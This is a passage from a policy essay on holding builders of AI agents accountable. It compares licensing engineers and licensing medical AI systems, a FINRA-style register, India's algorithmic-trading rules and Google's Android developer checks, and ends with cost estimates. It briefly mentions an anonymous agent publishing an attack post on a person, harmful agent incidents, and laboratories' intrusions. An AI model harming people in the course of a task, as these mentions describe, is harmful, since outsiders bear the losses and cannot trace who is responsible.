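Personal accountability adds a sanction that the company cannot absorb. NiFhaolain and colleagues argue that the modern corporation exists largely to shield people from personal liability. If a start-up releases a dangerous agent and goes bankrupt, its victims may get nothing, while its engineers can quickly find new jobs. A licensing board could at least suspend the engineer who approved the agent. Company liability compensates victims better, but a board is better placed to deal with an engineer who is repeatedly careless at different companies.

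The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants to divide responsibility further. Its recent brief gives separate duties to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, according to Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). That seems fairer than blaming one party, provided that patients do not have to sue all three to find out who was at fault.

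### Licensing the AI instead of the engineer

Some medical researchers would license the AI system itself. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) point out in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. The FDA's method is a poor fit for a generative model that can interpret a scan, suggest a drug and answer a patient's questions.

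Under their plan, a system would first pass competence tests and then work under supervision in approved hospitals, much as a newly qualified doctor does. Its licence would list the tasks it could perform, the patients it could treat and how independently it could act. It would take updated tests every year. A board could put it on probation, require changes or withdraw its licence, and would publish a record of these decisions, according to a summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

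In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a stricter version in JAMA for systems that work without human supervision. Each system would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the medical licensing examination. Bergman told Penn LDI that the system would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. The first licence might let it take medical histories and recommend next steps in one rural clinic, but not prescribe.

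This approach avoids much of the argument about who built what, because it regulates the system that treats the patient. A board can test that system on far more cases than a human candidate could attempt. If the system proves dangerous, the board can suspend it everywhere on the same day.

The examination is the weaker part of the plan. Among human doctors, high scores are linked to slightly fewer patient deaths, but human candidates also have ordinary abilities that nobody thinks to test. Sharma cites research on earlier models that did well in medical students' tests but could not write accurate notes from patients' records. Newer models may do both, but a board should not assume so from a test score. The supervised period would reveal more, because it involves real patients in the place where the system will work.

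Any deterrent effect of licensing an AI system falls on the company that sells it, because the system has no livelihood to lose. Such a licence is a form of product approval that borrows some useful ideas from medical training, and it would not identify the person who decided to cut testing short.

It could also make doctors responsible for things they cannot control. Bressman and colleagues would make developers liable when a system acts with high autonomy, but would make the supervising clinician and hospital liable for higher-risk tasks. Holding the clinician liable is reasonable only if the clinician has time to examine each decision.

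The effect of such a licence depends on its terms. According to GRIP, a regulatory news service, companies that sell medical agents want a single national licence, which would spare them from following different rules in every state. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would license the company that provides care through AI and bar regulators from protecting the economic interests of human practitioners. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that if a state took more than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence on its own sworn statement. An underfunded regulator might therefore license companies it had never examined. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

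Utah's draft law of 24 November is more demanding. The company would be accountable as a health care provider and have no protection from malpractice claims, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft distinguishes systems that only make suggestions from those that act before a clinician reviews the decision. A review would count only if a licensed clinician evaluated that specific output for that specific patient. The AMA opposes giving AI a doctor's licence at all, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* shows.

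This idea would be difficult to extend beyond medicine and other licensed professions. A medical board can compare an AI system with a competent doctor because doctors already have examinations, a legal standard of care and a defined list of things that only they may do. People don't need a licence to issue refunds or book travel, so a regulator would have to devise both the test and the pass mark for an agent that does this work.

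## How a registration rule for agent builders would work

A register of agent builders could borrow its wording from FINRA's rule for trading algorithms. A country could require registration of anyone "primarily responsible" for the design, development or significant modification of an AI agent, and drop FINRA's condition that the builder must work for a brokerage firm.

### One purchasing agent and its builders

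A laboratory trains a general-purpose model. A start-up connects the model to suppliers' websites and a payment account, and sells the result as an agent that restocks shops. A retailer with 30 shops buys the agent and rewrites its instructions. A hobbyist copies the start-up's design, runs it on a model anyone can download for free, and uses it anonymously to buy concert tickets for resale.

The rule is easy to apply to the start-up. Its founder decided what the agent should do and its lead engineer turned the idea into a product, so both would register, but the programmers under the lead engineer would not.

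The laboratory's researchers influenced the agent's behaviour more than anyone, but they did not design a purchasing agent and may not know that it exists. Read literally, the rule would treat them as suppliers of a component and would not require them to register. It could instead require the laboratory to register whoever approves each model for release. That would add few people to the register and cover a decision that affects thousands of products. However, the person approving the release could not judge whether the start-up's agent follows consumer law.

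The laboratory would still have to register someone for any agent it runs itself, including in tests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A register would show who was responsible for the tests, though not whether the allegation is true.

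A purchasing manager at the retailer rewrote the agent's instructions, which were a page of ordinary English. FINRA counts only changes to code as significant modifications. Exempting the manager for that reason would be a mistake, because instructions determine much of an agent's behavior, as code does for a trading algorithm.

Not every edit should count, however. Adding a new shop's address is as minor as changing a trading algorithm's data supplier. Telling the agent to choose the cheapest supplier instead of the most reliable one is more like changing the algorithm's benchmark. Raising the amount the agent may spend without asking from $500 to $50,000 doesn't change its logic but could do more damage than either. The rule would therefore have to cover changes to an agent's goal, tools and limits as well as its logic.

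That would require a purchasing manager to register, and perhaps to study for a week, before editing a paragraph. Many managers would probably edit it without registering. The start-up could avoid the problem by letting only its registered engineer change the riskiest settings. Its customers would lose some flexibility, but someone who understands the product would make those decisions.

### When the supplier changes the model

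Six months later the laboratory replaces its model with a newer one. The agent's instructions and tools stay the same, but it begins to accept suppliers' offers that it used to refuse. The update has changed the agent's behaviour more than most edits would, yet nobody at the start-up or the retailer has modified anything.

FINRA's rule does not deal well with a laboratory updating the model that a start-up's agent uses. In its order approving the rule, the SEC describes the duty as applying to a significant modification "by the member", meaning the brokerage firm. For agents, it would make more sense to treat the start-up's decision to use the new model as a significant modification. The registered engineer would then have to test the agent again and approve the change. This would work only if the laboratory announces its updates and keeps the old model available for a while.

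Requiring a regulator's approval each time a product's underlying model is updated would be impractical. If a laboratory updated its model six times a year and 10,000 products relied on it, the regulator would receive 60,000 applications a year because of that one laboratory. The regulator could more easily inspect a sample of the test results, which it would require each registered engineer to keep.

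The hobbyist designed, assembled and runs the ticket-buying agent alone, so the hobbyist is clearly the person primarily responsible for it. The law would require registration, but the hobbyist could ignore it as easily as the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could.

| Step | Who would register | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trains the model | Nobody, unless the rule covers model releases | The researchers who know the model best |
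| Start-up builds the agent | Founder and lead engineer | Junior programmers |
| Retailer rewrites the instructions | The manager, if the edit changes the agent's goal, tools or limits | Managers who make smaller edits or don't report them |
| Laboratory updates the model | The start-up's engineer, who approves its use | Everyone, if the laboratory does not announce the update |
| Hobbyist runs a copy | The hobbyist | The hobbyist, in practice |

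### When AI writes the code

Suppose an AI coding tool wrote 95% of the start-up's agent from the lead engineer's descriptions. The tool cannot register, and it would be absurd if nobody else had to.

FINRA treats an employee who directs an outside developer to build a custom algorithm as primarily responsible for its development. This suggests that a person who directs a coding tool and accepts its work is primarily responsible for the development too.

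It is harder to make sure this person understands the result well enough to judge whether it complies with the law. An engineer who has read only a tenth of the code may not understand it that well, though lead developers have always relied partly on code they did not write. A regulator could ask the engineer which tests they ran, rather than which code they wrote.

An agent may also create other agents, a case Blycha and colleagues include in their definition. If the purchasing agent sets up a helper to negotiate with suppliers, no person has designed the helper. The simplest answer is to make the person registered for the first agent responsible for the helper too, as the Chinese identity system does when it links sub-agents to a verified person. But a company could then register one employee for 5,000 agents that nobody could supervise. A limit on agents per person would be crude but would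 make this harder.

### Who could turn an unregistered agent away?

A trading algorithm normally reaches the market through a brokerage firm, which can lose its FINRA membership if it breaks FINRA's rules. An AI purchasing agent needs only an internet connection and a way to pay. A register of agent builders would therefore need some organisation that agents depend on and that could refuse to serve agents whose builders hadn't registered.

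A bank or card company could stop both the purchasing agent and the hobbyist's ticket buyer, because neither can buy anything without paying. Banks already check their customers' identities. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an agent's actions through such an account are attributable to the user by default. But an agent using its owner's card may look exactly like the owner, and a payment check would not affect an agent that publishes insults or breaks into a database.

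App stores could check agents that people install on their phones, but they would miss an agent that runs on the start-up's own server, where a business would probably want it.

Model providers could ask business customers for a registration number before letting them run agents. This would cover the start-up, and perhaps the retailer, but not the hobbyist, who downloaded a model and can run it without the provider. It would also let a few large AI companies decide who could compete with their own agents.

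Suppliers could refuse orders from unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents. If most large suppliers did this, registering would be worth the trouble even without a legal duty. A supplier that did it alone would lose orders to its competitors.

Whatever gate the law used, it would have to define which agents' builders must register. A rule for all agents would cover a parent who sets one up to book swimming lessons. FINRA avoided this problem by limiting its rule to systems that generate or route orders. A rule for agents could similarly start with those that spend other people's money, change other organisations' records or make medical decisions.

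### India's register of trading algorithms

India has a register with controlled access, but it doesn't require people to pass an examination like FINRA's just to write a trading algorithm. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, issued rules for ordinary investors who trade automatically through a broker. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) requires every automated order to carry a tag from the stock exchange so that officials can trace it. An exchange can also use a "kill switch" to stop all orders from one algorithm.

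Companies that supply algorithms must join a list kept by the exchange, but SEBI does not regulate them directly. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) judges them on their background, infrastructure and systems. They also declare any cyber incidents in the previous three years, but no auditor has to confirm the declaration, according to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). The broker is legally the principal and the supplier is its agent, so an investor with a complaint can go to the broker without working out who wrote the faulty code.

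The rules are stricter for a "black box", an algorithm whose logic the user cannot see. Its supplier must register as a research analyst, which has its own entry requirements, and keep a research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the supplier must register the algorithm again as a new one. Every agent built on a large AI model would be a black box by this definition, and each update might require a new registration.

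Investors who program their own algorithms face lighter requirements. They need to register an algorithm only if it sends more than ten orders a second to an exchange, according to Finsec Law's *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. They may share a registered algorithm with their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not with other investors.

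Below the limit, their orders still carry a generic tag. NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) defines it as twelve 4s followed by one digit for the order type. The tag alone therefore does not distinguish one investor's algorithm from another's, but the broker can tell them apart because each investor connects with a personal key from a fixed internet address. A fixed address costs 500 to 1,000 rupees a month, according to Flattrade's *Understanding NSE's Guidelines for Client-Generated Algos*.

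A speed limit makes sense for trading, where a fast algorithm can flood an exchange with messages. It would work less well for other agents. The post attacking Shambaugh was a single action, and the purchasing agent could ruin a small retailer with one order.

Even with brokers controlling access, the Indian system took 14 months to apply to everyone. SEBI had planned to start in August 2025, but brokers and suppliers needed more time to change their systems. SEBI (2025) required all brokers to comply from 1 April 2026 and barred those that missed earlier deadlines from taking on new customers for this kind of trading.

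The lighter treatment of self-taught programmers has already created a loophole. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that in November NSE warned brokers and suppliers not to pass off ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" ones. Investors who claim that status must confirm that they qualify and give up access to the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by their algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get this undertaking can be fined 5,000 rupees per client, up to a maximum of 100,000 rupees, so the fine stops rising after 20 clients.

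The exemption covers people who use programming knowledge to develop algorithms. It is unclear whether investors qualify if they ask an AI model to write the program. A similar exemption for hobbyists who build agents would have the same problem from the start.

There appear to be no published figures on whether the Indian rules have reduced losses, manipulation or faulty orders. Researchers could compare complaints about brokers that adopted the system in October 2025 with complaints about those that waited until April, although the better-organised brokers probably adopted it first.

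### Google's identity checks for app developers

Google is building a much larger register, for Android app developers. Developers must prove who they are and register their apps, or most users will find the apps difficult to install. According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, and provide government identification, evidence of their app-signing key, and a list of their apps' identifiers.

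Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compares Google's identity check on app developers to the ID check at an airport, which is separate from the bag search. Google confirms who the developer is but does not use the check to review the app. The aim is to stop criminals from returning under a new name after Google removes a harmful app.

The checks took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they will begin to spread worldwide in January 2027, starting with seven distributors and later covering apps from any source. Google says that registering an app takes less than ten minutes and that registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations.

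Google's comparisons of malicious software from inside and outside its app store don't show how much of the difference comes from knowing developers' names. In 2025 Google reported more than 50 times as much malicious software from apps downloaded from the internet as from its own store, Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) raised the figure to more than 90 times for apps from outside the store. Google Play has checked developers' identities since 2023, but it also reviews apps, and criminals may prefer to distribute theirs where nobody reviews them.

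Frey says Google has seen "firsthand" how much the checks on Google Play helped, but the announcement gives no figures from before and after 2023. The four countries could now provide such figures, but Google chose those countries because fraudulent apps were a particular problem there, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one anyway. A fair test would compare them with other countries that had similar levels of fraud.

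The main objection is that a register of developers could endanger some of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance. A government that wanted to arrest the developer could demand their name from Google. EFF also expects volunteers to stop writing Android apps, and thinks the register will strengthen Google's control over competing app stores. An open letter opposing the scheme has 56 signatories from 19 countries, according to *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* by It's FOSS.

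F-Droid, an independent and free catalogue of apps, builds each app from its public source code and signs it with its own key, so that a developer cannot slip in something harmful. OSnews argues that the scheme does not allow for this arrangement and that F-Droid could not continue in its present form. If that is right, checking developers' identities could weaken a safeguard based on checking the software itself.

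Google has made some concessions. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying or showing identification. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that experienced users can still install unregistered apps after changing a setting, confirming that nobody is pressuring them, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours. The wait is a clever defence against fraudsters who urge people over the phone to hurry. Given these concessions, the campaign exaggerates when it claims that people will no longer be able to develop apps without registering.

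The concessions do little for the surveillance app's developer, who needs thousands of users and would have to persuade each of them to wait a day. They would suit a hobbyist who builds an agent for friends. But limiting the number of devices makes less sense for agents, because one agent on one computer can contact a million strangers.

### Linking agents to people

An identifier could link an agent to a responsible person without making that person's name public. Chan and colleagues describe checking a person's identity and then attaching it to the agent or its actions. They compare this to a number plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only to people authorized to see it, for example in a legal dispute. An agent could also prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who.

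This would answer part of EFF's objection, provided that the intermediary could resist improper demands. The dissidents' developer would still have to trust it.

Most organisations do not yet distinguish their agents well enough for this. *AI Identity* (2026) cites research in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys, which are passwords for software. If ten agents share a key, the log may show that one deleted a customer's records but not which one. Giving each agent its own key would help investigators even without a government register.

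The number of agents is another difficulty. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company, so someone who wants to hide can put many agents between themselves and the harm. A register that required a form for every copy would be unworkable. The rule would have to register people and product versions, and let software issue temporary identifiers to the copies.

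*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes using cryptography to bind an agent's identity to identifiers that people already have, such as an e-mail address. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes ETHOS, a proposal for a global register of agents with compulsory insurance. Blycha and colleagues would register each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, and check its authority each time it acts. They argue that existing technical systems can show that an agent had permission to use a tool but not who is legally responsible for it.

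None of these designs comes with evidence that it has reduced harm. They also depend on the cooperation of websites and companies, which must be able to recognise an agent's identifier for it to be useful. A criminal can remove an identifier from a message or run an agent without one. Identifiers would therefore work best if websites and companies treated a missing one as a reason to refuse the agent.

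A useful record for the purchasing agent would list the retailer's name, the version of the laboratory's model, the start-up's registered engineer and the person who approved the current instructions. If the agent mistakenly ordered 40,000 umbrellas, an investigator could then see whether the order came after a change to the model, the product version or the instructions.

### What an examination might cost and prevent

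Nobody has counted the people who build agents or the harm that their agents do, so any estimate of costs and benefits must rest on guesses. The following figures are illustrative assumptions for a large country that requires an examination:

- 100,000 builders would have to register.
- Their examination would cost $1,000 each per year. This allows for 45 hours of study at $80 an hour and $400 in fees, spread over five years, plus $200 a year for refresher courses.
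- Agents would cause 10,000 incidents a year in which an outsider suffered a real loss.
- Registered builders would be responsible for 60% of those incidents.
- Ignorance of the rules would cause 20% of them.
- Studying for the examination would prevent a quarter of the incidents caused by ignorance. This borrows the difference between financial advisers who took the two versions of the Series 66, which is at best a rough guide.

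The examination would then prevent 10,000 × 60% × 20% × 25% = 300 incidents a year. It would cost $100 million, or about $333,000 per incident prevented. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Worse case | Cost per incident prevented | Better case | Cost per incident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders who register | 500,000 | $1.7 million | 20,000 | $67,000 |
| Cost per builder per year | $3,000 | $1 million | $500 | $167,000 |
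| Incidents per year | 1,000 | $3.3 million | 100,000 | $33,000 |
| Share from registered builders | 20% | $1 million | 90% | $222,000 |
| Share caused by ignorance | 2% | $3.3 million | 50% | $133,000 |
| Effect of studying | 5% | $1.7 million | 50% | $167,000 |

The examination is worth its cost only if the average incident it prevents would have cost more than these amounts. Many incidents would be wrong orders or deleted files that cost a few thousand dollars. A few could be enormous. Avoiding one loss as large as Knight Capital's would pay for more than four years of examinations, although an examination probably would not have prevented that particular loss.

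The number of incidents affects the result most, but it affects the case for any precaution. The share caused by ignorance matters more when choosing between an examination and an alternative such as compulsory tests before release. Regulators know very little about that share. The Singapore survey of medical AI developers suggests that ignorance is common, but the laboratories' intrusions in 2026 followed lapses that anyone could have recognised as dangerous without studying the law. If only 2% of incidents come from ignorance, the examination costs ten times as much for each incident it prevents.

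A register without an examination would be much cheaper. If it cost $200 per builder per year, mostly for staff to run it and investigate complaints, the total would be $20 million. It would match the examination's value for money if it prevented 60 incidents a year, or 1% of those registered builders were responsible for. That seems achievable if the register keeps a few repeat offenders from starting again under new names, but neither India nor Google has published figures that would show whether it is.

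Limiting the examination to riskier work would also make it more cost-effective. Suppose that only 5,000 people build agents that move large sums or make medical decisions, that those agents cause 1,000 incidents a year, and that 90% of these come from registered builders. With the other assumptions unchanged, the examination would cost $5 million and prevent 45 incidents, at about $111,000 each. The average loss per incident would probably be greater too. However, builders would then have a reason to describe their agents as less risky than they are, just as Indian brokers described ordinary investors as programmers.
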